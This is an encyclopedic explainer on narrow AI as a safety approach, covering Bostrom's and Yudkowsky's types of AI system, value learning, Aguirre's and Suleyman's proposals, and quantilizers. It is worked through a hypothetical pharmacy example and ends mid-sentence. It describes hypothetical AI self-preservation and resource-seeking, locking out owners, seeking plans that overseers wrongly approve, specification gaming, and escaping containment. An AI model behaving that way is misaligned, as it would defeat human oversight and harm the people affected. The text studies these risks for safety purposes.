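# Narrow AI: confining systems to limited tasks and limited values

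## What can be narrow about an AI system

Narrow AI usually means AI that does one kind of work, such as playing chess or recognising faces. People usually contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the mental work people do. Many current AI products fit neither description well because they run on general-purpose models, which are trained on broad data and can handle a wide range of tasks, some after further adaptation.

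In AI safety research, narrowness is also a proposed way to make systems safer. Developers would give a system a limited task, teach it only the values that the task needs, and withhold the abilities and permissions to do more. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more capable than people. Much of the rest comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others wrote about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. These writers were writing about hypothetical machines, and some of their terms fit today's systems only loosely.

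### Four separate limits

An AI system counts as narrow if its developers have limited at least one of its goal, learned values, abilities and permissions. In a hypothetical system that keeps a hospital pharmacy stocked, the goal is the result the system chooses its actions to achieve, such as full shelves until Friday. Its learned values are what it has learned about the staff's wishes, for example that they would rather overpay than run out of insulin. Its abilities are everything it could do if nobody stopped it, which may include writing software or negotiating with suppliers as well as forecasting demand. Its permissions are the actions, accounts and resources the hospital has made available to it, which might include a purchasing account with a spending cap but not patient records.

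A system can have one of these limits without the others. If the invented hospital gives the reordering to a general-purpose model, the model has a small goal but can still write code and answer questions about chemistry, because the assignment doesn't remove those abilities.

A system with narrow abilities can also have an open-ended goal. An automated trading program can do almost nothing except trade, but its goal is more profit, so its work is never finished. A system's learned values can likewise be narrow while its goal is open-ended. A music service may have learned nothing about a listener except her taste in songs, yet it selects songs to increase hours of listening, which can always go up.

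Limits on an AI system's permissions are the easiest to confuse with limits on its abilities. A general-purpose model on a computer without a network connection keeps all its abilities but can't use some of them, and an administrator can reconnect it in a minute. Alignment researchers call this kind of confinement "boxing". Its entry in the index of Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* is sarcastic about whether it makes a system safe ("That'll make it safe, right??").

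Bostrom sorted such precautions into capability control, which restricts what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it pursues. The first covers abilities and permissions, and the second covers goals and values. The division relies on his orthogonality thesis. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, states this thesis as the claim that cognitive abilities are largely independent of a system's final goals. If that is right, a designer can't rely on a limited goal to keep a system weak, or on great ability to give it good goals.

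Some precautions belong to both families. In *Limited AGI* (2017), Yudkowsky described a bounded goal as a hybrid, since the system must both aim for a bounded amount and put only bounded effort into it at every level of its internal organisation. He also warned that abilities may be hard to remove cleanly. A general system would have no separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes, so an engineer couldn't simply make one of them weaker.

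### Optimisation and what goes wrong with it

Most of the worry about broad goals concerns optimisation: searching among possible actions or plans for those that score highest on some measure. The standard mathematical model of an optimiser assigns each outcome *o* a number *U(o)*, its utility. A plan *π* makes some outcomes likelier than others, and its expected utility is the sum of their utilities, each weighted by its probability under the plan:

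EU(*π*) = Σ P(*o* | *π*) × U(*o*)

An expected-utility maximiser picks the plan with the highest expected utility, however small the gain. Suppose the hypothetical pharmacy system scores 1 if the shelves are full on Friday and 0 if they aren't. An ordinary order gives a 95% chance of full shelves, so its expected utility is 0.95. A duplicate order from a second supplier raises this to 0.97, and buying up the region's whole supply raises it to 0.971. The score doesn't include effects on other hospitals, so the maximiser buys up the supply. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, an enchanted broomstick floods a workshop to be surer of filling one cauldron.

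The problem in that example was partly that the measure left out something people cared about. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A measure may track a purpose well in ordinary conditions, but strong optimisation selects unusual cases where the measure is high, and it can be high because of errors in the measure.

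Suppose each plan's score is its true worth plus an error, where worth and error are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. Among plans that score 2, the average true worth is 1; among plans that score 10, it is 5. Harder selection still finds better plans in this case, but the average gap between score and worth grows from 1 to 5. If very large errors are much more common than very large true worth, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and extra searching barely improves the chosen plan.

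A system's actions can also completely break the link between a measure and its purpose. If the invented hospital counted full shelves, a system could score well by refusing to dispense any medicine. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), alignment researcher Rohin Shah argues that people are unlikely to write a good specification just by thinking hard, since even small errors in one can produce bad results.

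A different difficulty arises even with a goal that looks harmless, because many unlike goals share the same useful intermediate steps, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2008, and Bostrom's version names five steps: preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. A stock-keeping system can't fill shelves if someone switches it off, and a larger budget makes nearly every order easier. So even without a survival instinct, a planner that searches widely enough will tend to rank plans that protect its operation and budget above plans that don't. Yudkowsky expected the pull towards greater power to appear "in all sorts of places" inside an advanced system, and thought designers would have to avert it in each.

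How far instrumental convergence applies to a machine depends on the machine's planning. In the comments under *Superintelligence 16*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant objected that if everything has a goal and goals are dangerous, then everything is dangerous, which is absurd. He argued that any physical process can be described as heading somewhere, and that the danger comes from adaptive planning towards the goal. That seems right. A thermostat has a target temperature but no representation of its off switch, so it can't plan to guard the switch. A general-purpose model controlling a heating system might represent its off switch.

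### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Because hand-written measures fail in these ways, many researchers want systems to learn from data what people want. How much a system should try to learn is a separate choice. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described two ends of a spectrum in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*.

At the ambitious end, the system learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. If she died tomorrow, it could carry on her aims, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. Over months or years, such a system might pursue subgoals she would never have picked because it calculates that they serve her real aims better. At the narrow end, the system learns her present subgoals and her instrumental values, which are things she values for what they lead to. For example, it learns that she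 is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix one software bug without introducing others. It may correct errors that she would recognise as errors, but it doesn't try to replace her short-term goals with wildly different ones.

In Shah's more technical version of ambitious value learning, the system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. He offered this as an answer to what he called the specification problem, which is how to define the behaviour people would want, leaving aside how a real machine would compute it. The definition can therefore assume unlimited computing power and data, and even the freedom to place a person in a simulated world with false memories and record what she does. A real system might also act on the function before it had finished learning it, or meet conditions in which what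 it had learned no longer held.

In January 2019, Shah described narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in some domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to novel circumstances. The domain can be tiny, as with a program that works out which foods someone likes, or very large, as with one that identifies a person's life goals and helps achieve them. If the domain is expanded to every possible input, the result starts to resemble ambitious value learning. Shah conceded that this comparison is awkward, because he had defined ambitious value learning by the utility function it specifies and narrow value learning by the behaviour it produces.

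A commenter under Shah's post pointed out that his definition differed from Christiano's. The commenter compared the two using behavioural cloning, in which a system copies a demonstrator's actions, and approval-directed agents, which choose the action they predict an overseer would rate highest. Both count as narrow value learning under Shah's definition because they can behave well in a domain, but the commenter suggested that neither counts under Christiano's, because neither is designed to learn anyone's subgoals. Shah agreed with the reading of his own definition and said he had reused the term on purpose because he believed both definitions described the same thing. He was unsure about the reading of Christiano's, replying that a good enough copying system would have to learn instrumental goals to work. Christiano later described narrow value learning as a substitute for imitation learning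 or approval-direction, which supports the commenter's reading, since a substitute for a method isn't usually an example of it.

Whichever reading is correct, the two definitions require different tests. Suppose the invented pharmacy system copies a pharmacist's past orders. It meets Shah's definition if its orders are good across the situations the pharmacy encounters, which a tester can check by watching it. Under Christiano's definition, the tester also needs to know whether the system has learned what the pharmacist was trying to achieve, and good orders alone don't show that. Christiano's definition also isn't limited to a domain. The instrumental goals he thought a system might learn include "acquiring resources and other influence in the world" and staying in effective control of one's AI systems. Those goals are narrow only compared with a complete account of what people ultimately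 want.

A workable definition that draws on each of these is that narrow value learning means learning what people want within a limited domain, including the subgoals they are pursuing there. Shortening this to "short-term preferences" is a mistake. Christiano once used "narrow preferences" and "short-term preferences" interchangeably, but *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, compiled by the researcher Wei Dai, records that he stopped. As a commenter there understood the difference, a system serving someone's short-term preferences might decline her request because she would prefer another action if she thought for longer, whereas a system serving her narrow preferences does what she said.

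### Oracles, genies, sovereigns, tools and tasks

Bostrom divided advanced AI systems into four types, or "castes". Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), defines three of them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign autonomously pursues objectives that may be long-range. The fourth type, the tool, is a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", as quoted by a reader under *Superintelligence 16*.

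Yudkowsky's task-directed AGI, a close relative of the genie, follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task by this definition, because more effort always yields a better result.

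| Type | What it does | What the type limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Permissions: it acts only through its answers | Abilities, and the goal behind the answers |
| Genie | Carries out one command, then waits | Goal: people choose each one | Abilities, permissions, and how large a command may be |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own towards objectives that may be long-range | Nothing by definition | All four |
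| Tool | Computes and displays results | Goal: the design includes none | Abilities |
| Task-directed AGI | Follows orders that bounded effort can complete | Goal: each has an end | Abilities and permissions, though small tasks make it possible to limit both |

None of these types limits ability by definition. Bostrom thought that each could more or less emulate the others and that little separated genies from sovereigns, so the types differ mainly in their approach to control. According to *Superintelligence 15*, he also thought that anyone who could make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI. His example of an oracle that is also narrow in ability is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and does nothing else.

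The tool is the disputed entry. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tools as a safer design. In a passage quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he described a system that would score the possibilities and display its conclusions, with "no driving utility function of any kind, just like Google Maps". Bostrom answered, as Grace read him, that a strong enough search process more or less amounts to a goal. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about oracles, arguing that a system must steer its own thinking to find good answers and that this steering is already optimisation.

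Some defenders of tools proposed a different limit. One, commenting under *Superintelligence 16*, argued that a tool or oracle may have goals like any agent and is safe because it lacks the power to do harm. His example was a system that must solve a problem within a fixed budget of energy and then halt. In the table's terms, this limits the resources a system may use instead of its goal, and Bostrom's reply about search doesn't address that version.

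The term "task-directed AGI" can also be misread. Yudkowsky treated it as another name for the genie, and his *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) describes it as carrying out short-term goals that its users identify. Yet a commenter on Arbital reported that people who first hear "task AI" picture a system without autonomy, though the term is meant to describe an agent that may act autonomously but has a bounded goal. Waiting for orders and having a goal with an end are separate properties. If a genie's owner commands it to make as many paperclips as possible, it will never finish and wait for the next command, so it meets Bostrom's definition but not Yudkowsky's.

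## Deciding whether to confine a system

Suppose a hospital pharmacy stocks 400 medicines, buys them from a list of approved suppliers and has a fixed monthly budget. The hospital could build a program that forecasts demand and proposes orders, or it could give the whole job to a general-purpose model with email and purchasing accounts. The forecasting program can do less. Whether that makes it safer depends on whether four arguments for confining AI systems apply here, since each relies on a premise that can be false for a particular job.

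### Less to specify

Describing a narrow task may be far simpler than describing everything people care about. Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI uses Yudkowsky's example of curing cancer. Explaining to a machine how to do that without killing patients or causing other damage would be hard, but he thought it might be easier than explaining all of human values. Building a task system instead of a sovereign might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one. A task system can also ask its users what they meant, before it starts and while it works, so the description needn't settle every case in advance, as long as the system detects which cases are ambiguous.

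Confining a system assumes that whatever the description of its task leaves out doesn't matter to the task. In an ordinary week at a pharmacy, stock levels, expiry dates and prices cover nearly everything. But in a national shortage, someone has to make decisions that stock rules don't cover, such as whether the last doses of an antibiotic go to intensive care or to a clinic across town.

Christiano doubted that the saving was large. He argued in the comments under the entry that a system needs a good model of its user anyway, because it can't carry out instructions well without predicting what the user would count as harm. Yudkowsky replied that a cruder rule might be enough: avoid needless effects of any kind, and report the large ones so that a person can check them. Such a system could make a burrito without predicting what people would think of AI burrito-making and its long-term impact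 on society. Yudkowsky put the chance that a sovereign is much harder to build at more than 50%. He also allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting a machine to do anything its makers specify, in which case a sovereign might be only 1% harder. Both men were guessing, since nobody had built such machines. The saving is easier to see for a job as small as reordering medicines, because a pharmacist could write most of what matters on one page.

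### Outputs that people can test

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a University of Leeds preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, makes the case for testing using the example of policing. To build a narrow system, engineers have to define the task in advance, collect examples labelled with the right answers, and train the model to match those answers. This work also gives them an error rate, which they can compare across ethnic groups or ages to look for bias. They can also vary the inputs to see which ones drive a prediction. One police force's findings are useful to another because both use the system for the same task.

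Testers can measure much less when a general-purpose model writes free text. Its summary of a witness statement can contain only true sentences and still mislead by leaving something out. The model might also describe people from one ethnic group as "aggressive" and people from another as "distressed", and counting errors would not reveal the pattern. Even automatic tests can make testers overconfident. Relins and Birks cite Rein (2025), who gave models programming tasks with automatic tests and found that code that passed was often still unfit for use.

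This assumes that people agree on what a correct output is, and that future cases resemble the tested ones. The invented pharmacy easily meets the first assumption, since a year of records gives 400 × 52 = 20,800 weekly forecasts to compare with what the wards used. The second assumption is less certain. If the hospital uses a certain antidote twice a year, those two uses barely affect the overall error rate, so a program could be useless at forecasting demand for the antidote and still score well. A new disease would also make last year's records a poor guide.

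A testable system can still be unsafe, and Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow systems have a poor record in criminal justice. They also argue that narrow systems take labelled data, specialists and time to build, so organisations deploy few enough of them for auditors to keep up. With a general-purpose model, by contrast, each new use takes about as much work as writing a prompt.

### Skills the system doesn't have

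A program that only forecasts demand can't deceive a pharmacist or copy itself to another computer. Acting against one's operators takes skills such as planning, persuasion or breaking into computers, and a system without them can't do it, whatever its goal. Yudkowsky thought designers could in principle limit a task system to the power its tasks need, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. One design on Arbital, the "behaviorist genie", would understand the material world, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology, but would model human minds very little or not at all, so it would be badly equipped to manipulate anyone.

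The argument for confining a system holds only if the job can be done without the dangerous skills and the system actually lacks them. Forecasting meets the first condition. Negotiating with suppliers may not, because it involves predicting what the other side wants and how it will react, as manipulation does. A system can fail the second condition when developers hide a skill without removing it, and researchers have struggled to remove skills from trained models in ways that last.

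Limiting a system's skills also protects only against a system that works against its operators. The insulin shelf can still end up empty because of a bad forecast, even if the system deceives no one, and people can misuse a system that has no plans of its own.

### Long-term decisions that people keep

In Yudkowsky's picture of a genie, people choose short-term goals that they expect to lead to good long-term results, and the machine carries them out without forecasting the distant future itself. This works if people can judge where the short-term goals lead and have time to keep choosing them.

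Christiano thought the time would run out. He compared the genie with what he called an act-based agent, which predicts the instruction a person would give and follows that prediction. He suggested taking a genie that behaves safely when people are involved and building a copy that consults a person only occasionally and predicts the person's answer the rest of the time. The copy should fail catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the original genie would have failed too. The original needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision. Making those decisions well may require other AI systems, which also need people, so the human effort could grow exponentially.

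Yudkowsky was unconvinced that an accurate guess would be safe. A powerful system searching for proposals that people would approve might find one that would kill them but that they would mistakenly approve, and its prediction of their approval would be correct. Christiano agreed that something might go wrong if a system optimised its plans to avoid objections, but said that a system should never do this. They therefore disagreed partly about whether designers could prevent a system from doing that kind of search.

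Finding time to check a system's output is a problem with ordinary software too. If the pharmacy's program proposes 400 orders a week and a pharmacist spends two minutes on each, checking them takes more than 13 hours. Staff would soon approve them unread. If the program instead flags the 30 orders that differ most from the usual amounts, checking takes an hour, and the pharmacist can add information that isn't in the program's data, such as a ward closing for repairs.

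That division of labour fails when the AI system writes the analysis itself. Relins and Birks point out that a reviewer can't find mistakes in a long summary without already knowing the material or working through it again, which uses up the time the summary was meant to save. People can also hand a decision to the system without noticing. An AI-written summary of a police incident may look like paperwork, but a supervisor may rely on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

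### An obedient system tempts its users

Yudkowsky called moral hazard the obvious disadvantage of a task system, meaning that whoever controls a powerful, obedient machine will be tempted to misuse it. That temptation lasts as long as they use the system. With a sovereign, people are tempted mainly during development, when they may not yet hold much more power than anyone else.

None of the four safety arguments addresses this temptation. In the invented pharmacy, a manager who hears that a shortage is coming could order three months' supply of a drug and leave the neighbouring hospital with none. She could do this while using only approved suppliers, staying within budget and finishing by Friday. Limiting the size of each order wouldn't stop her, since she could place several small ones.

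One response is to make the system less obedient. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes a spectrum between a system loyal to its user and one that acts for humanity as a whole. A system in between would mostly obey but might refuse to break the law or harm other people. To refuse well, though, it would have to recognise harm to people outside its task, so its designers would have to teach it more than the task needs. The narrow task was attractive because it gave them less to specify, and they would lose some of that advantage. The hospital could more easily cap the number of weeks' stock anyone can buy and have a second person review the totals.

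### Recent recommendations

Aguirre proposes avoiding the combination of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that only people now have high levels of all three, and that a machine with all three could replace people wholesale and escape their control. He worries least about systems with only one, such as an auction bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or the Go-playing program AlphaGo (intelligent within a single game). Systems with two are more useful but would take major effort to manage. For example, a self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent but not general, because it could only drive.

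Part of his reasoning is that it's easier to predict what kinds of things a narrow system can do. A top chess program makes moves nobody can foresee, but it won't do anything except play chess. People may fail to predict both a general-purpose model's particular answers and the kinds of things it can do. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it acquired abilities they had not predicted or intended.

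Aguirre proposes a law that would hold companies strictly liable if they build or run systems high in all three properties, meaning that they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove fault. The liability would also be joint and several, so all the companies responsible would be liable and would have to divide the cost among themselves. A developer could avoid these rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it had strong enough guarantees of control. He wants such a guarantee to include a numerical estimate of how likely a failure is and a reason to believe it, as engineers give in other safety-critical fields.

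Aguirre acknowledges two weaknesses in the scheme. The first is that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, so it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. The second is that some narrow, passive systems may still be dangerous, and he would probably regulate an expert virology system more strictly for this reason. This exception is important because his intersection describes the danger of machines that replace people or escape their control. Someone planning an attack with a virus needs only expertise in one field and can supply the autonomy themselves.

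Organisations can also match a system's intelligence to its job. Many requests to chat systems are simple, such as looking up a fact or summarising a document, and a weaker model can handle them more cheaply and with fewer abilities for someone to misuse. A good match depends on how dangerous the job is as well as how hard it is. Even a weak model can be misused, because a determined user can combine its answers to several innocent questions into something harmful.

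Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has proposed limiting the scope of machines far more capable than people. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) announced a team at Microsoft AI to build systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. He wrote that nobody he had met could explain how to keep a self-improving superintelligence safe, and that people would have to contain and align it constantly, forever. He claimed that a series of systems that each excelled in one domain would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges".

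Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published medical cases, compared with about 20% for the best human doctors. That result is evidence that focused systems are useful, but it doesn't test whether they are easier to contain. Suleyman also calls MAI-DxO an orchestrator, which ordinarily means software that coordinates other models, so its focus may come from the coordination rather than from limits on the models' abilities. He lists an even broader application first, an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, get things done and feel supported.

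Microsoft's later statements are mostly about control. *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Suleyman argued that developers must be able to enforce limits on a system before they work on its values, and that alignment without such limits amounts to "asking nicely". It also reports that a revised agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 had freed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently. Microsoft was therefore already free to build general systems when Suleyman proposed domain-specific ones on 6 November.

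By autumn 2026 Microsoft had also published a code of conduct for its own models and opened it to public consultation. Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed* quotes Suleyman on this approach: "We'll happily trade some autonomy for control." He told an interviewer that AI should do useful tasks under human control and shouldn't set its own goals, as Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’* reported. CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings* quotes an essay in which he called controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity "an immense challenge". In Aguirre's terms, these statements are all about autonomy. None of the commitments in the three news reports restricts a model to one domain, so they don't show Microsoft carrying out the half of its 2025 proposal that called for narrow systems. Suleyman acknowledged in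 that proposal that companies building less safe systems might move faster. Critics of tool AI similarly object that narrow systems will be too weak to compete.

Relins and Birks recommend that an organisation prefer a narrow tool if one can solve the problem and it has the data, methods and expertise to build it. They admit that organisations often can't build one, because the training data may not exist, the task may be too new, or development may cost too much. In those cases, they say, the organisation should document why no narrow tool would work, so that it adopts a general-purpose model out of necessity and not convenience. For policing, they would pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have methods and findings for the particular task. In the meantime, a force with no viable narrow tool would have to do without AI for that task.

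They also want organisations to classify a system by "the model, not the wrapper". If a general-purpose model performs any step in a process, the whole process counts as general-purpose. This rule is stricter than the argument about testing requires. A hospital could force a general-purpose model to output only a number for each medicine, and testers could then measure its error rate as they would for any forecaster. But the model would keep all its other abilities, and nobody could trust its explanation of a number just because the number was right. The strict rule makes sense for an organisation that wants a system to be safer because it lacks other skills, but it matters less to one that only wants accurate forecasts.

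### A decision for the pharmacy

These arguments and recommendations suggest a short procedure for someone deciding whether to confine a system.

1. Imagine the system without limits and list what could go wrong. Yudkowsky advised thinking about sovereigns before task systems because people who begin with a limited design may dismiss problems too early.
2. Write down the inputs, the outputs and what counts as a good result. If people can't agree on a good result, an error rate won't mean much.
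3. Ask what harm the system could do if it worked perfectly for the wrong person.
4. Look for a viable narrow tool. If there isn't one, record the reason and choose the weakest general-purpose model that can do the job.
5. Decide which decisions people will keep, and check that they have time to make them.

In the invented pharmacy, an unlimited system with email and a purchasing account could overspend, buy from an unapproved supplier, hoard a scarce drug or obey an instruction hidden in a supplier's message. The job needs very little of that freedom. The inputs are stock counts, past use on each ward, expiry dates, prices and delivery times, and the output is how much of each of the 400 medicines to order. A good result means no medicine runs out, little expires and spending stays within the budget. These aims conflict, so the staff have to say how much waste they will accept to avoid running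 out of insulin.

A dishonest employee could use the system to hoard drugs or to favour a supplier who had bribed her. Both would be serious, but the hospital can limit both abuses with a cap on stock and a second reviewer. It wouldn't need the precautions that suit a virology system.

A narrow tool could do most of the work because the hospital has years of records and forecasting demand is a familiar statistical problem. New medicines have no records, so a pharmacist would set those quantities by hand. A forecasting program also can't read suppliers' letters about delays. The hospital could use a general-purpose model to extract the new delivery dates, but a misread date would change an order, so under Relins and Birks's rule the whole system would count as general-purpose. If only a dozen letters arrive each week, it is simpler for staff to type the dates into a form.

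The pharmacists would keep control of the list of medicines, the approved suppliers, the budget and any rationing during a shortage. They would also review the 30 or so unusual orders each week, which they have time to do. On these facts, the hospital should choose the narrow forecasting program. If it later wants the system to negotiate prices, it should repeat the procedure, because negotiation involves free text and persuasion, and success is harder to define for negotiating than for keeping medicines in stock.

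## Setting a goal that can be finished

A small job can still give a system an endless goal. The enchanted broomstick that Yudkowsky borrowed from a Disney film has only one cauldron to fill, and in Arbital's fuller version it also has a deadline of 1 pm. It scores each outcome *o* by a simple rule:

*U(o)* = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise

The rule concerns one container and one morning, and no outcome can score above 1. The workshop floods anyway.

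### Why the broomstick keeps pouring

Suppose the broomstick pours until the cauldron looks full. Its camera may be faulty, or its memory of the picture may be corrupt, so it puts the probability that the cauldron really is full at 0.99. The expected utility of stopping is then 0.99. Suppose also that each further bucket removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. After *n* extra buckets,

EU = 1 − 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ

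which gives 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 and so on. The first extra bucket adds 0.009 and the second adds 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, because a careful reasoner never treats a claim about the world as completely certain, a principle known as Cromwell's rule. A maximiser takes every gain, and this score puts no price on a wet floor. The broomstick therefore pours for as long as it can.

The broomstick's owner could penalize it for using water. If each extra bucket lowered its score by 0.0005, the broomstick would stop after two, because the third would add only 0.00009. But it would still gain from anything that raised its certainty without a penalty, such as locking its owner out so that he couldn't empty the cauldron. He would have to penalize that as well, along with every other trick he could think of.

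A satisficer instead accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Filling the cauldron once gives 0.99, so the broomstick can do that and stop. The threshold removes the reason to compare acceptable plans, whereas the original score's maximum of 1 still left the maximiser comparing plans by tiny differences in probability.

However, the satisficer may also flood the room. Flooding might give an expected utility of 0.99999, which also passes the threshold, and the rule doesn't rank acceptable plans. Whether the floor stays dry depends on which acceptable plan the search finds first. The rule also gives no weight to anything that happens after 1 pm.

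A satisficer could also accept a plan to build a maximiser and give it the job, since a maximiser is very likely to fill a cauldron. Yudkowsky therefore said that a satisficer is not "reflectively stable", because it could accept a plan to rewrite itself as something that optimises harder. He wanted what he called mild optimisation, in which the system does the job reasonably well, stops, and doesn't accept plans to create other systems that optimise harder. He listed this as an open problem.

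Even a stable threshold for the main planner wouldn't limit the whole system, because a large system has parts with jobs of their own. Yudkowsky's example is a part that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible. Similarly, a part instructed to estimate the water level as accurately as possible could always use another camera or another hour of computing, even long after the main planner has met its goal. Each part therefore needs its own stopping point, such as an estimate accurate to within two centimetres or a limit of ten seconds of work.

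### Choosing at random among good plans

The threshold rule left the choice among acceptable plans to chance, with unknown probabilities. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to control those probabilities. Her design, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which assigns each plan a probability, such as the probability that a competent person would choose it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random according to their base probabilities, so plans people often choose remain more likely than plans they rarely choose.

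If *D(a)* is the probability of plan *a* in the base distribution, the quantilizer picks it with probability

*Q(a)* = *D(a)* / *q*

when the plan is in the best fraction, and zero when it isn't. A plan that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left. If several plans tie there, as they easily could when scores are only 0 or 1, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares the remainder among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

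The formula means that no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If costs can't be negative, the expected cost can't rise by more than that factor either, even if the designer left some costs out of the score. According to MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, Taylor also showed that no other strategy that keeps costs this low does better.

Suppose a person asked to fill a cauldron floods the room once in a million attempts. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer floods it at most 100 times as often, or once in 10,000 tasks. It may well come close to that limit here, because flooding the room raises the chance of a full cauldron and so ranks near the top. Over 1,000 independent tasks, the chance of at least one flood is then up to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, compared with about 0.1% for the person.

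Tasks that aren't independent can be much worse. Suppose a disaster takes three steps in a row, and a person would take each step one time in a hundred, so they would complete the sequence one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with *q* = 0.01 could raise the probability of every step to 1 and cause the disaster every time. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and multiplying the risk at each step is one way this can happen. Choosing one complete plan at the start avoids the repeated multiplication, but then the system can't respond to events the plan didn't cover.

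Quantilizers are unlikely to hand the job to a maximiser. A person filling a cauldron almost never builds a superhuman optimiser to do it, so a base distribution drawn from human behaviour gives that plan a tiny probability, which remains small after dividing by *q*.

How small should *q* be? Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divides a plan's true worth into the written score *U* and a hidden part that the designer left out. He assumes that people's demonstrations are decent, so that the hidden part averages no worse than −*k* across them. If the hidden part can only be a loss, the quantilizer's expected worth is at least

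E[*U*] − *k*/*q*

where the average of *U* is over the plans it might pick. Take some invented figures: people's plans score 10 on average, the best tenth score 18, the best hundredth score 20, and *k* is 0.5. Copying people guarantees 9.5. Setting *q* to 0.1 guarantees 18 − 5 = 13, but setting it to 0.01 guarantees only 20 − 50 = −30, because the small improvement in score doesn't pay for the larger possible loss.

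The guarantee disappears if hidden effects can be unlimited gains as well as unlimited losses. People's plans might then include rare, enormous benefits that cancel out rare, enormous harms, and the quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. In that case, only copying people exactly has a guarantee. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), a plainer account of the same work, Carey thought unlimited gains and losses were the right way to model a fully general, autonomous task, whose effects could spread anywhere. A limited task is a better candidate for quantilizing, though he thought experiments were still needed to find out whether realistic and important tasks qualify.

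His own tests had mixed results. He changed three standard simulated tasks so that the written score differed from the real aim, then compared quantilizers with a system that maximised the score and one that imitated people's demonstrations. In Hopper, where a simulated robot should move forward, the score rewarded leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the maximiser could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which was penalised under the real aim. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded being far to the right, so the maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish.

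The quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three tasks. They beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where the version with *q* = 0.01, which learned from roughly the best 38 of 3,835 demonstrations, did substantially better. In the other two they did somewhat worse. Video Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee, so the guarantee didn't predict where quantilizing would help. One reason may be that Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, and such networks only approximate the distribution in the proof.

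Finding a trustworthy base distribution is the larger difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apple, but this leaves open the question of where to get a heap that can be trusted. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn considers the obvious modern source, a language model trained on human writing. A developer could ask the model to describe how a good and capable person would do the task, collect many drafts and use the best one. For *q* = 0.01, that takes about 100 drafts per answer, and Jermyn doubts that the improvement is worth the extra computation compared with using a bigger model.

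He also worried that in the best draft, the model might be imitating a person who only thinks of himself as good, or an AI system pretending to be a capable human. Unusual drafts become more likely as the selection becomes stricter. A commenter replied that quantilizing was meant to be safer than training a system to maximise a score, and that an unsafe training distribution mattered more than the strictness of the selection. The *Quantilization* entry on the online forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could practically build.

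### Charging for side effects

A quantilizer avoids flooding only to the extent that people do. Another approach is to subtract something from the score whenever a plan changes the world more than it needs to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied this in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. At each step *t* the system receives

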